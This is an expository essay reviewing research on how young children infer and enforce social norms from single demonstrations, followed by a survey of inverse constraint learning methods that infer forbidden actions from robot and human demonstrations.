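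When the first puppet acted, the two groups protested about equally, as in 2011. When the second puppet acted, children who had received the demonstration protested in normative terms in an average of 0.42 of the two games, compared with 0.13 for the others. Other kinds of protest were about equally common in both groups, at 0.58 and 0.54. From the third puppet on, there was no reliable difference of any kind.

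Butler and colleagues conclude that teaching affects how strongly children hold to a norm, not whether they infer one. They had predicted a difference at the second puppet, which makes the result more convincing than if they had found it by searching through all five. But the difference is small and short-lived, and even the children who had received the demonstration objected in normative terms in only about a fifth of games by then.

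Children could reasonably give more weight to an action when someone is teaching it to them. They see only one allowed action whether they are being taught or watching a stranger go about her own affairs, but the absence of other actions is more informative when they are being taught, because a teacher had a reason to show other ways of using the object and the stranger did not. Butler and colleagues cite earlier work in which preschoolers took a demonstration to convey everything they needed to know about a new toy.

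### Before the third birthday

Children under three don't seem to infer norms from minimal cues as readily as older children do, and may need more support or spoken instruction, according to Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019). In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, they taught infants a simple game-like action and found that the infants would correct someone who then did it differently. They interpret this as an early sense of how "we" do things, which comes before the impersonal rules that children enforce from around the age of three.

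Infants who can't yet talk may expect conformity to bring approval. In *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) showed 11-month-olds animated stories and measured their pupils, which widen when something unexpected happens. In one story, a character knocked two balls together. A second character did the same, and the first was pleased. A third either did this too or threw the balls in the air. The first two then either welcomed the newcomer or turned away angrily.

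The infants' pupils widened more when the pair rejected a newcomer who had acted as they had, or welcomed one who had acted differently. The infants seemed surprised by these combinations of action and reaction, not just by seeing something new, because neither the new action nor the angry reaction had an effect by itself.

The finding comes from 29 infants and appeared in only one of two measures. Köster and Hepach had also expected infants to look longer at the surprising endings, but the infants didn't. A control in which objects moved by themselves had no effect on the pupils, which suggests that the infants cared about what the characters did and not just whether events were consistent. But this control used only one trial of each type and about 20 infants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

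Köster and Hepach acknowledge that their result might reflect only what infants expect to happen, not a sense of what ought to happen, though they favor the view that it is an early, implicit form of normative understanding. The task was also easier in one respect than the one three-year-olds faced in 2011. The infants saw two characters perform the action and one of them approve, so they did not have to infer a rule from a single act that nobody commented on.

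### From protest to a norm

The argument that a protesting child has grasped a norm has several steps:

1. The child objects to an act when it departs from what an adult did or taught, and objects less to the same act when it doesn't.
2. So she isn't objecting because she dislikes the act or because it doesn't work.
3. She gains nothing by objecting.
4. She is therefore holding the puppet to a standard that she believes applies to people in general.

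The experiments support the first step well, especially the one in which Max builds with blocks after saying either that he will dax or that he won't. That comparison also makes it unlikely that the children simply disliked what he did.

Children in the 2011 experiment, however, may sometimes have thought Max had failed at something. In the block task, both he and the man got the block into the gutter. But in another task, the man pushed a wheel into a bucket, set the bucket upright and put the lid on it, whereas Max turned the bucket upside down and balanced the wheel and then the lid on top. A child might well have told him what to do because she thought the wheel belonged inside, just as she might have told him which end of the pencil to use. This can't easily explain why the man's manner made a difference, unless children also thought a confident man was more likely to have had a goal.

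People may follow a norm for selfish reasons, so it matters whether the child has anything to gain. Jensen and colleagues note that someone may comply just to avoid punishment. An onlooker who objects to a violation that doesn't affect them seems to care about how the group does things, but they may also be seeking a reward, such as an adult's approval. In the 2011 experiment, the adult probably weakened this motive by turning away and pretending to write while Max acted, but he or a colleague was still in the room. Li and colleagues point out that earlier studies had not fully ruled out other motives for performing conventional actions.

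Researchers infer that children who object believe in a general standard largely from what the children say. In *Young children enforce social norms* (2012), Schmidt and Tomasello emphasize that preschoolers often use generic normative language. Self-interest does not easily explain this language, which the two researchers attribute to children's growing identification with their group. "It does not go like this" does sound like a claim about the game rather than the speaker's wishes. However, the 2011 protest figures count such statements together with plain commands and tattling to the adult. The children also judged only one puppet at a time, so their protests can't show how widely they thought the rule applied.

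### Surprise and pushy words

Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, thinks young children's protest can be explained without supposing that they grasp norms. She argues that their early compliance and enforcement depend on general learning processes shared with many other animals. In her account, children learn to think about rules as rules later, largely from other people through conversation and interaction.

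On Heyes's account, a child who has just seen a block pushed across a board expects to see it pushed again. When Max tilts the board instead, he violates this expectation, which the child finds unpleasant. She has also learned that copying adults tends to bring smiles and other rewards, and she may sense that these are now less likely. She tries to bring back the familiar sequence of events by saying "No!", "Stop!" or "must". Heyes calls these "pushy words" because the child has discovered that they change what other people do. The child can protest in this way without believing that Max has done anything wrong.

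Heyes adds that the children have no evidence that the adult's behavior is common or required. They see one person do something once, in one setting, without anyone approving. She writes that if their protests do express norms, their normativity is "perverted rather than promiscuous".

This objection seems right when the adult is plainly improvising, but it is too strong when he seems to know the objects, because children bring experience from outside the experiment. If objects that adults handle confidently have usually turned out to have a proper use, one confident act with a new object is decent evidence that it has one too. A general-purpose learner could pick up this expectation, so Heyes need not deny that children have it. But a child who used it would be inferring how people use the object, not merely reacting to a surprise.

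Several findings fit Heyes's account well. Children who had not copied the man rarely protested, as expected if performing an action makes it more familiar. Two-year-olds gave commands but used few normative words. Heyes suggests that the adult's confidence had an effect because copying adults who acted without hesitation has benefited children in the past, so they expect more benefit from doing so.

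Children also learn to enforce norms partly by watching others do it. In *From imitation to implementation*, a study of 120 two- and three-year-olds, children protested more against an action after seeing an adult object to it than after seeing a demonstration alone. Only the three-year-olds also enforced the norm when the action was new, which suggests that they had learned more than which action to object to.

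Heyes also cites evidence that people of all ages tend to confuse what is common with what is right. After hearing that a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music, children aged 4 to 13 disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained their disapproval with phrases like "that's not allowed". Children and adults even disapprove of animals that behave unusually for their species. This tendency could help explain how a child gets from watching an act to objecting to its alternative. It also means that normative words do not always show that the speaker has identified a real norm.

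Other findings are harder to explain by surprise alone. Children have seen building blocks used for building many times, including just before the daxing game, yet they objected when Max said he would dax and then built. Similarly, Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2009), in *Normativity and context in young children's pretend play*, found that three-year-olds protested when a character joined a pretend game but used an object for its real purpose, as if someone joined a game in which a pen was a carrot and then wrote with it. They did not protest when the character did the same thing without having joined. Rakoczy (2008) likewise found that two- and three-year-olds protested specifically against acts that didn't suit the pretend situation. If children simply preferred familiar acts, they should not have objected to an object's usual use.

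Heyes could reply that children's expectations depend on the circumstances, and that after hearing "I'm going to dax" they expect daxing. That would explain the result with the blocks, and perhaps the pretend games as well. But a child who forms such expectations is already keeping track of which actions belong to which game, which is a large part of knowing a rule. The remaining dispute is whether she sees a departure as wrong or merely unexpected.

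In a reply to Heyes, Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) agree with much of her case against an inborn system specialized for norms, but deny that the alternative has to be as simple as hers. They think young children start with ordinary abilities to understand what people intend and to share activities with them, and that these abilities already involve some idea of getting things right or wrong. They point out that many experiments controlled for how familiar the actions were. They also cite evidence that children protest selectively, taking into account, for instance, who owns an object or whether the person breaking the rule acted freely.

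Their reply is brief and doesn't work through how Heyes might explain each finding. For example, if children protest less when a puppet couldn't have acted otherwise, they may be excusing it, but they may also be less surprised because they could see what it would do. The evidence on ownership seems harder to explain by surprise, since a child can watch two people take the same hat from the same hook and object only to the one who doesn't own it. In another reply, Westra and Andrews (2023) are broadly sympathetic to Heyes but believe that an even wider range of processes contributes to how people handle norms.

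Heyes proposes two experiments to decide between the accounts. One would make the puppet's action as familiar to the child as the adult's. The other would first reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If she is right, protest should fade in the first experiment and reverse in the second, so that children object when the puppet copies the adult. If children are applying explicit rules, neither change should have much effect.

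These experiments may not separate the accounts as cleanly as she hopes. Seeing an action often is some evidence that it is allowed, and a reward from an adult is some evidence that it is right, so a child who understood norms might change her mind in both experiments. A better test would make the action familiar in a way unrelated to the game, as was done with the building blocks.

Brain recordings haven't settled the question either. Heyes mentions a study in which preschoolers watched an adult rip a page out of a library book. When shown pictures of people doing harm, the children who had protested differed from those who hadn't in an early brain response associated with attention and perception. This is consistent with her view that protest has automatic roots. But a child who knows that tearing up library books is wrong may also react more quickly to harm, so the finding doesn't count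 against the other view.

### Children in other societies

Most of the evidence on three-year-olds comes from a small number of German children. Rakoczy and colleagues, Schmidt and colleagues in 2011, and Butler and colleagues all recruited from German daycare centers or preschools, with between 16 and 24 children in each condition or age group. The three teams shared members and used similar puppets and some of the same games. The main result of the 2011 study was large enough to be convincing with groups of this size, but the effect of teaching on responses to the second puppet needs to be replicated with more children.

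Heyes describes research contrasting "tight" cultures such as India and Japan, which have many strict norms and tolerate little deviance, with "loose" ones such as the Netherlands and Ukraine. A child in a tight culture might learn early that most actions have a correct form, and so be quicker to see a norm in a new one. Particular kinds of normative behavior also appear at different ages in different societies. According to research that Heyes cites, children in China start to favor people they have seen helping others at age three, and German children at age five.

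Some of the relevant behavior seems to be widespread. Butler and colleagues note that children in different cultures, including Bushman children in the Kalahari, copy an adult's steps even when these are plainly unnecessary. But copying an action is not the same as demanding it of others. Research on sharing also suggests that early similarities between societies may not last. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, a 2026 study of children in the Congo Basin, reports that differences between societies in how generously children behave begin to grow at around 7 to 10 years old, well above the age tested in most protest experiments.

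Differences in enforcement could also hide similarities in what children have inferred. Heyes cites ethnographic evidence that adults in small-scale societies rarely accept a personal loss to punish someone unless that person has seriously harmed them or their relatives. A three-year-old who grows up among such adults might watch the same act as a German child and infer the same norm, but see no reason to tell the puppet about it.

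## Inferring a prohibition from the reward a demonstrator gave up

Everyone who fetched the cup by the wall walked four steps, although the route across the rug takes only two. A rule against walking on the rug would explain the extra steps. The demonstrators gave up nothing by staying out of the pantry, so that choice needs no explanation. A learner that knows the nominal reward can therefore treat the two unused routes differently.

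Kim and colleagues make the general argument that an action is probably forbidden if the policy that earns the most reward would take it and the demonstrator doesn't. Chou and colleagues had used a stricter version in 2018. If a demonstration is the best that the rules allow, any trajectory that completes the same task at a lower cost must break a rule, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. A learner can use this argument to infer examples of violations from demonstrations that contain none.

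### What the argument takes for granted

The learner has to know what the demonstrators want. If all ten people dislike the feel of the rug, they will walk around it whether or not there is a rule. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, mention drivers who take a longer route for the scenery. An observer who assumes these drivers only want to arrive quickly could conclude that the direct road is closed.

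The demonstrators also have to be reasonably good at getting what they want. Someone who learned the way to the cup when a sofa stood on the rug may still walk along the wall out of habit after the sofa is gone. Chou and colleagues allowed for imperfect demonstrators in an experiment where people steered a simulated car around a box and between some trees. They treated any path with less than 90 percent of the cost of the human's path as certainly unsafe. Above that, the probability fell steadily, and a path with 95 percent of the cost had an even chance of being unsafe. As they had expected, the learned map had larger errors than in any of their other experiments. Allowing for more imperfection also makes each demonstration less informative. If people may take up to twice as many steps as they need, a four-step walk along the wall is no evidence against a two-step route across the rug.

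Finally, the demonstrators must have known about the better option and been able to take it. Suppose a hatch behind a curtain leads to the cup in one step. The learner has a floor plan that shows the hatch, but the visitors don't know about it. When none of them uses it, the learner concludes that it is off limits. A visitor on crutches may know about the rug but be unable to cross it. The learner would be right that something stops this visitor, but wrong to apply the limit to anyone else.

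### Weighing routes by their reward

Scobee and Sastry turned the argument into a calculation of probabilities, and many later methods build on theirs. They started from an existing model of imperfect choice, in which people usually pick options with high rewards but sometimes pick worse ones:

P(route) = e^(β × reward) / Z if the route is allowed, and 0 if it is forbidden

Z is the sum of e^(β × reward) over all allowed routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how closely people pursue the reward. At β = 0 they choose at random among the allowed routes, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best one. With β = 1, each additional step makes a route about 2.7 times less likely. The formula is exact only when every action has a predictable result.

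With β = 1 and a nominal reward of −1 per step, the four remaining candidate rules about the cup give these probabilities:

| Forbidden | Rug | Wall | Pantry | Likelihood of ten wall trips, compared with no ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 1 |
| Pantry | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Rug | 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 570 million |
| Rug and pantry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 billion |

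If nothing is forbidden, a visitor takes the wall with probability 0.117. If the rug is forbidden, the probability rises to 0.881, which is 7.5 times as high. Ten independent trips along the wall are therefore 7.5¹⁰, or about 570 million, times as likely under a rug ban as under no ban. Setting β to 0 makes choices random and recovers the size principle. The same ten trips are then only 58 times as likely under a rug ban as under no ban, and the ratio for a pantry ban is the same. Taking rewards into account breaks this tie, because a ban on the pantry alone makes the ten trips only 1.17 times as likely as no ban does.

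The figure of 570 million assumes that the ten visitors decided independently. If nine of them were just following the first, the odds drop to 7.5 to 1. The figure also compares a ban only with no ban. If people disliked stepping on the rug as much as walking ten extra steps, a ban would explain the trips only 1.003 times as well as that dislike would. The calculation therefore makes it nearly certain that something kept people off the rug, but not that it was a rule.

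### Where to stop adding bans

Forbidding the pantry as well as the rug makes the ten trips another 3.6 times as likely, although nothing in them shows that the pantry is forbidden. The extra factor arises because the model allows for mistakes. With only the rug forbidden, it predicts that people will go through the pantry on 12 percent of trips, and nobody did. After a hundred trips along the wall, the factor would be about 325,000. The factor is smaller if the model assumes people make fewer mistakes. With β = 3, it is only 1.025 after ten trips.

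In any environment, forbidding something that no demonstration contains reduces Z and so makes every demonstration more likely. Scobee and Sastry show that the most likely set of constraints rules out the largest share of the behavior expected without constraints, while leaving every demonstration possible. As with the size principle, a learner that may forbid any combination of state-action pairs ends up forbidding every pair it hasn't seen.

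One remedy is to penalize each constraint, as in the formulation in Liu and colleagues' survey. But a fixed penalty only delays the ban, as does a strong initial belief in a permissive rule. With a penalty of 5 on the log-likelihood, the pantry would still be treated as permitted after 39 trips along the wall, but prohibited after the fortieth.

Scobee and Sastry themselves address this problem by adding constraints one at a time and stopping early. Their program starts with no constraints. In each round, it bans whichever single state, action or feature absent from the demonstrations would rule out the most of the remaining expected behavior. This greedy method may miss the best set of bans, which is very hard to compute for large problems, but it always rules out at least 63 percent as much expected behavior as the best set of the same size.

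The program stops when another ban would bring its predictions only slightly closer to the observed behavior. Scobee and Sastry measure this difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions and behavior match exactly. In the cup example, the divergence is 2.14 with no bans, 0.13 with the rug banned and 0 with both routes banned. In their main experiments, each new ban had to reduce the divergence by more than 0.1. With that threshold, the program would ban the rug and then the pantry. With a threshold of 0.2, it would stop after the rug.

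They chose this measure because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations. A drawback is that the program would ban the pantry as readily after one trip along the wall as after ten.

In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the constraints the program found were real. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for the opposite corner of the bottom row rarely had a reason to move that way. The program inferred false bans more often when it had fewer demonstrations or accepted smaller improvements.

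Scobee and Sastry tested their program on the paths of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The program missed some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three free squares as forbidden. Accepting smaller improvements would have led it to mark more of the obstacle, but probably more free squares too.

The method can't infer a constraint that a demonstrator breaks even once. If an eleventh visitor runs across the rug, a ban on the rug gives that trip a probability of zero, so the program discards the ban no matter how many people walked around it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this and suggest allowing for constraints that demonstrators occasionally break.

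### Finding the forbidden part of a shortcut

The shortcut to the cup begins on bare floor by the door, crosses the rug and ends on bare floor again. Knowing that this trajectory breaks a rule isn't enough to identify which part breaks it. The rug is the obvious guess here, but a robot in an unfamiliar building may have only a grid of positions.

Chou and colleagues counted how many sets of forbidden cells remain possible in such a case. Their grid had 25 cells, so there were 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets. The actual forbidden cells formed a U shape. They compared a learner that used only the safe demonstrations with one that also used the higher-reward paths the demonstrators had passed up.

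| Demonstrations | Possible sets, safe paths only | Possible sets, with inferred unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The learner can infer the most from a shortcut that changes the demonstration as little as possible. If the shortcut replaces only one cell of the demonstrated path and earns more reward, the new cell must be forbidden. A shortcut through five unfamiliar cells shows only that at least one of them is forbidden.

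The last three possibilities in the grid differ in two cells. No task has a higher-reward path that goes through only one of these cells, so more demonstrations wouldn't help. Chou and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. A learner can be certain only about forbidden states within one step of the edge of a forbidden region, because any path that goes deeper has already passed through other forbidden states. If visitors walk around a large carpet, an observer can learn that its border is off limits but can only guess about the middle. To infer the status of the middle, Chou and colleagues add an assumption, for example that neighboring cells tend to have the same status.

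### A game between a policy and a constraint

Listing every possible trajectory works for a small grid but not for a robot with many joints. Kim and colleagues instead set up inverse constraint learning as a game between two parts of a program. One part searches for the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint. The other then searches for the constraint that penalizes the policies found so far most heavily relative to the demonstrator. The two alternate for many rounds.

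In the cup example, the policy starts with no constraint and crosses the rug. The part of the method that learns the constraint then penalizes the rug, because that is where the policy and the demonstrators differ. The policy now goes along the wall as the demonstrators do, so no constraint can separate its behavior from theirs. The method never tests whether the pantry is forbidden, because going there would not increase the policy's reward.

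This result depends on the policy being a strict maximizer. Kim and colleagues warn that programmers commonly keep a policy slightly random during training, which leads it to visit every place it can reach. The constraint part then gains by forbidding every place the demonstrators never visited, including the pantry. Kim and colleagues address this by combining demonstrations of several tasks.

They also prove that, for a single task, the game produces at least one constraint under which the best policy earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and violates the true constraint by at most ε̄T more than the demonstrator does. Here T is the number of steps in the task, and ε̄ is the average regret, which measures how much better a single constraint chosen with hindsight would have done than the constraints actually chosen. With a suitable method for choosing constraints, the average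 regret shrinks toward zero over more rounds.

The part about reward is easier to prove. In each round, the policy may violate the current constraint no more than the demonstrator does. Copying the demonstrator is therefore always permitted, so the best permitted policy earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator.

The part about safety assumes that the true constraint is among those the program can choose. In each round, the policy violates that round's constraint no more than the demonstrator does. Low regret then means that, averaged over the rounds, the policies don't violate any single available constraint much more than the demonstrator does. This includes the true constraint, so at least one policy must violate it at most slightly more than the demonstrator does.

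The proof requires only that the program match the demonstrator's safety, so the demonstrator need not be efficient. If people walk around the rug out of habit, the program may do the same, and will still earn as much reward as they did. This is an advantage over the argument from higher-reward paths, which works only if there is a limit on how inefficient demonstrators can be.

However, the guarantee covers only the policy's behavior in the same task, so the inferred constraint can still be wrong. A constraint that forbids both the rug and the pantry satisfies the guarantee, because the best policy still walks along the wall. Kim and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases to recover the exact constraint, because the demonstrations provide no evidence for choosing between two constraints that differ only in places the demonstrator never goes.

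They did recover the true constraint in simulations of a four-legged robot with a speed limit or a boundary it must not cross. They gave the program the form of the constraint, a linear function of the robot's speed or position, so it had to learn only the parameters. When they added random noise to the demonstrator's actions, the program no longer recovered the constraint exactly, but it still found a policy that was as safe as the demonstrator's and got more reward.

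### Letting a simulated policy break the rules

A policy that plays this game has to break the true rule to learn about it, which is harmless in a simulator. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used a simulated policy to extend Scobee and Sastry's method from small grids to continuous movement. A neural network gives every state-action pair a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training raises the scores of pairs in the demonstrations and lowers the scores of pairs the simulated policy visits. If a pair appears equally often in both, its score stays about the same.

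*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of standard tests for such programs. It also added a method that learns a range of plausible scores for each pair rather than a single score, so it can represent uncertainty where data is sparse. In the robot tests, the forbidden region is where the robot would earn the most reward. For example, a pendulum earns more on its left side, and the constraint stops it from swinging too far left. This is a sensible way to test whether a program can learn from forgone reward, but a program could do well on all of these tests and still be unable to find a forbidden region that offers no extra reward.

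Raising scores for the demonstrations and lowering them for the simulated policy creates conflicts where the two overlap. The faster trip, across the rug, starts at the same door and ends at the same cup as the demonstrated trip along the wall. If training lowers the score of everything on the faster trip, it lowers the scores of the door and the cup while the demonstrations raise them.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, avoid this by treating the simulated behavior as a mixture. The demonstrated states are known to be allowed. The states on a better-rewarded trajectory have no labels, since some are allowed and at least one probably isn't. Their program works as follows:

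1. It runs the current policy from the same starting points as the demonstrations and keeps only the trajectories that earn clearly more.
2. It labels a state on these trajectories as forbidden if it lies farther than a chosen distance from every demonstrated state.
3. It trains a network to separate the demonstrated states from the forbidden ones, including those it found in earlier rounds.
4. It updates the policy to respect what the network has learned, then starts again.

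In the cup example, the door and the cup stay unlabeled because they are near where people walked, and only the middle of the rug becomes forbidden.

In one test, a robot arm had to learn that its user wanted it to move more slowly than it could. Peng and Billard compared the learned forbidden region with the true one by dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered, so a perfect match scores 1. Their method scored 0.87 and produced a policy that broke the speed limit in 3.5 percent of steps, compared with 0.77 and 28.1 percent for the 2020 method.

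The method did less well at mapping obstacles in three dimensions. In one version of the program, the learned region covered 94 percent of the forbidden space, but only 48 percent of the region was actually forbidden. In another version, those figures were 99.9 and 42 percent. The arm almost never hit anything, but it lost access to a lot of free space.

The inferred prohibition depends heavily on the distance in step 2. Peng and Billard say that in the obstacle task this distance roughly represents how far the demonstrations are from the real obstacle, which is part of what the learner is trying to find out. If the distance is zero, the learner treats nearly every state the demonstrators didn't visit as forbidden. In a task with 18 quantities to track, Peng and Billard set the distance by guessing that about 80 percent of the states an unconstrained policy visited were forbidden.

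### Imagining better alternatives

Both approaches still need a simulator or a robot to try out actions. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using only safe demonstrations to learn a model of how the robot moves. Their program then uses the model to predict what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted differently.

The program takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and makes 64 variations by randomly changing the actions. It scores each variation by adding the predicted reward over those steps to an estimate of how much reward the robot could still earn from where it ends up. The estimate matters because a burst of speed might earn more reward over 24 steps but leave the robot about to fall. The program keeps the variations that score higher than the demonstrator's actions and treats them as violations.

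Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is valid under ideal conditions. Suppose the demonstration earns the most reward that the rules allow, and someone finds a detour from one of its states that scores higher than the demonstrator's own next steps. The score includes the most reward that one can earn from the end of the detour without breaking a rule. If the detour broke no rule, one could take it, continue in the best permitted way and earn more in total than the demonstrator did, which contradicts the assumption. So the detour must break a rule. If there is no permitted way to continue from the end of the detour, its score is minus infinity, so it can't be higher than the score of the demonstrator's next steps.

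A route that scores higher than the demonstrator's must break a rule, but one that scores lower may or may not. Crossing the rug scores higher than the demonstrator's walk along the wall, so it counts as a violation. Going through the pantry never scores higher, so the program gets no label for it.

The proof also assumes a perfect model and a perfect estimate of future reward, neither of which the program has. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked its selections against the true constraints, which the program had no access to. In five simulated tasks, between 92 and 100 percent of the selected variations contained a violation. In one task, a running robot must not go back past a certain point. None of the selected variations broke this rule on the first step, but 83 percent were breaking it by the last, so looking only one step ahead would have found no violations.

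When Zhang and colleagues trained the program only on imagined violations, it learned a constraint so strict that it rejected every movement in a large set of recorded behavior, in all five tasks. They balance this with a second source of information, the mathematical conditions that hold at the best allowed solution. If a small change would have earned the demonstrator more reward and they didn't make it, a constraint must be blocking that change at that point. For example, someone who cuts a corner as closely as possible without touching the flower bed shows where the edge of the bed is. Used alone, this second source usually made the constraint too permissive.

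The second source can be enough when the form of the rule is known in advance. With a single demonstration, Zhang and colleagues estimated a boundary at −2.98 for one robot, when the true value was −3. For another robot, whose demonstrations were further from optimal, the estimate was −2.05 instead of −3.

### Checking the results

Zhang and colleagues first tested the full method on four mazes with hidden obstacles. The learned and true forbidden regions had an average overlap of 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recorded behavior that may include violations. The scoring was lenient in one respect, because for every method the researchers marked the 15 percent of positions with the highest scores as forbidden. The overlap therefore measures how well each method ranked the positions, but not whether it would have drawn the boundary in the right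 place by itself.

When a planner used the learned maps, it spent between 4 and 9 percent of its steps inside the obstacles, compared with 14 to 21 percent for ICSDICE. Even with a perfect map, the planner spent up to 6 percent of its steps cutting through their corners in three of the mazes.

The harder tests used simulated walking and running robots. The table gives the average number of violations in 1,000 steps, and the share of recorded movements that the true and the learned constraints allowed.

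| Rule | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, Zhang and colleagues | Reduction | Truly allowed | Allowed by learned constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot: speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% | 77% | 68% |
| Four-legged robot: joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% | 63% | 53% |
| Hopping robot: foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% | 45% | 24% |
| Running robot: position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% | 51% | 36% |
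| Two-legged robot: speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% | 26% | 20% |

Violations fell in all five tasks, though results varied a lot across the ten runs per task. The running robot improved least, and its standard deviations were 49 and 59 violations, so that improvement could be due to chance. The two-legged robot still broke its speed limit in 7 percent of steps. Another baseline, SMODICE, had about half as many violations on that task but earned much less reward.

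The last two columns show that the learned constraint was stricter than the true one in every task. For the hopping robot, it allowed only about half of what it should have. Even with the second source of information to balance the imagined violations, the method tends to forbid too much.

The program learned the constraint from safe demonstrations alone, but the researchers then trained the robots' policies partly on 200,000 recorded movements from a collection that included violations, after filtering them with the learned constraint. They did this to keep the comparison with earlier methods fair. The violation counts therefore don't show how well a robot would do if it had access only to safe behavior.

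Knowing the true reward mattered a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a reward predicted by a trained network, violations rose in all five tasks, from 15 to 89 for the four-legged robot's joint speeds. Training the network to match how the true reward changes from place to place reduced violations again, but doing so requires already knowing the true reward. Zhang and colleagues list the need for a known reward as a limitation, along with the need to adjust settings for each environment and the risk that the model of the robot's movements is wrong away from the demonstrations.

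### Demonstrators who want different things

All of these methods assume that the demonstrators share one goal. If one visitor to a house is in a hurry and another prefers soft flooring, a learner that assumes everyone is in a hurry will misread the second visitor's detours as evidence of rules.

Demonstrations from different people can also help. For example, two visitors might both have a reason to cross a rug because it is the shortest and softest route. If neither crosses it, the learner can't easily attribute their avoidance to one person's unusual taste.

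Shah and colleagues built a program for such mixed groups. Its input is a set of demonstrations that aren't labeled by who produced them. The program estimates how likely each demonstration is to come from each type of person, then uses these probabilities to estimate what each type wants. It also adds shared constraints one at a time if they make the whole set of demonstrations more likely. Then it updates the probabilities and repeats the process.

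One test of the method used a small grid world with grass, rocks and water. Ten demonstrations came from agents that liked grass and ten from agents that liked rocks, and none of the agents could enter the water. The program inferred both sets of preferences and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary tiles that neither type of agent had happened to visit.

In a comparison on a 5-by-5 grid, the program's average error was 0.027, or less than one tile. A descendant of Scobee and Sastry's method had an error of 0.25, and the 2020 method 0.36. Most of the program's advantage may come from estimating preferences from the demonstrations at all, rather than from telling the two types apart. In a further test, Shah and colleagues made the program treat everyone as the same type. It still estimated preferences, and it found the forbidden tiles almost as well. On a measure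 that combines missed and false bans, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.891 instead of 0.907, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

The program needs the number of types in advance, and it can only represent absolute bans. Distinguishing a ban from a dislike that everyone shares is a harder problem. In the grid world, the estimated preferences of both types included an aversion to water, alongside the ban. Agents that hate water and agents that may not enter it would both walk around the pond, so adding a second type doesn't separate these explanations if both types hate water.

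## Whether the learned rule is the one the demonstrator followed

A learner can predict everything a demonstrator does and still be wrong about the rule. Suppose someone driving through a forest steers around a tree in the direct path. The learner may infer a rule against the harm itself, hitting the tree, or a rule that keeps a margin around that harm, such as not approaching the tree too fast. It may instead attach a penalty to that part of the forest, just large enough to account for the detour. All three predict the same trip, but they could lead to different behavior in another car or if the detour became longer.

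### The tree and the point of no return

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) use the driver and the tree to examine what inverse constraint learning recovers. They borrow two terms from control engineering. The failure set contains every state in which the harm has happened, here meaning that the car is touching the tree. The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and every state from which the driver can no longer prevent the harm. A state can include the car's speed and heading as well as its position.

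A car heading straight for a tree that has fallen across the road needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, where v is its speed and a is its braking rate. At 20 meters per second (72 km/h) with braking of 8 m/s², that is 25 meters, so a car 24 meters from the tree is already in the tube, though it has not yet crashed. At half the speed it needs only 6.25 meters, so the same spot is still safe. The full definition also allows for disturbances such as wind or poor grip. A state belongs to the tube if no way of driving guarantees safety against the worst of these disturbances.

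Qadri and colleagues prove that a driver who avoids only the failure set behaves just like one who avoids the whole tube. A car that enters the tube is bound to hit the tree, so a driver who never hits the tree can't have entered the tube. The tube includes the failure set, so a driver who stays out of the tube also never hits the tree. The two rules therefore permit the same ways of driving, and the same one earns the most reward under both, so demonstrations alone can't show which rule the driver had in mind.

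The proof assumes that entering the tube always leads to a crash. But if a state is in the tube only because of what the worst gust of wind might do, a driver could pass through it on a calm day without crashing. Such a demonstration would show a learner that the driver wasn't avoiding the whole tube. The result therefore best describes a careful driver who avoids every state from which the worst gust could cause a crash.

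A second theorem concerns which set a learner ends up with. It uses an idealized version of the game between a policy and a constraint, in which both the demonstrator and the program's policy behave slightly at random. The program starts with no constraint, so its policy sometimes visits every state, including those in which it hits the tree. The demonstrator sometimes visits every state outside the tube. The program then scores each state s by comparing how often the two visit it:

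c(s) = log(ρ_policy(s) / ρ_demonstrator(s))

Here ρ is the frequency of visits. The demonstrator never visits the tube, so the score is infinite there and finite everywhere else. After one round, the program has marked exactly the tube as forbidden.

The learner finds the tube only because the demonstrator goes everywhere else. A pantry the demonstrator never visited would get the same infinite score as a crash. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that such complete coverage is difficult to guarantee, though demonstrations of many tasks come closer to it. With ordinary demonstrations, a learner of this kind will probably forbid much more than the tube.

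Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to get around a circular obstacle in a wind. An agile version of the car could reverse faster than the wind could push it, while a less agile version could barely reverse. They ran the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues on about 200 combinations of start and goal, then compared the learned regions with tubes from a standard solver that was given the obstacle's location. The regions looked similar to the tubes, and the less agile car's region was larger even though the obstacle was the same. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to places that the demonstrators seldom visited.

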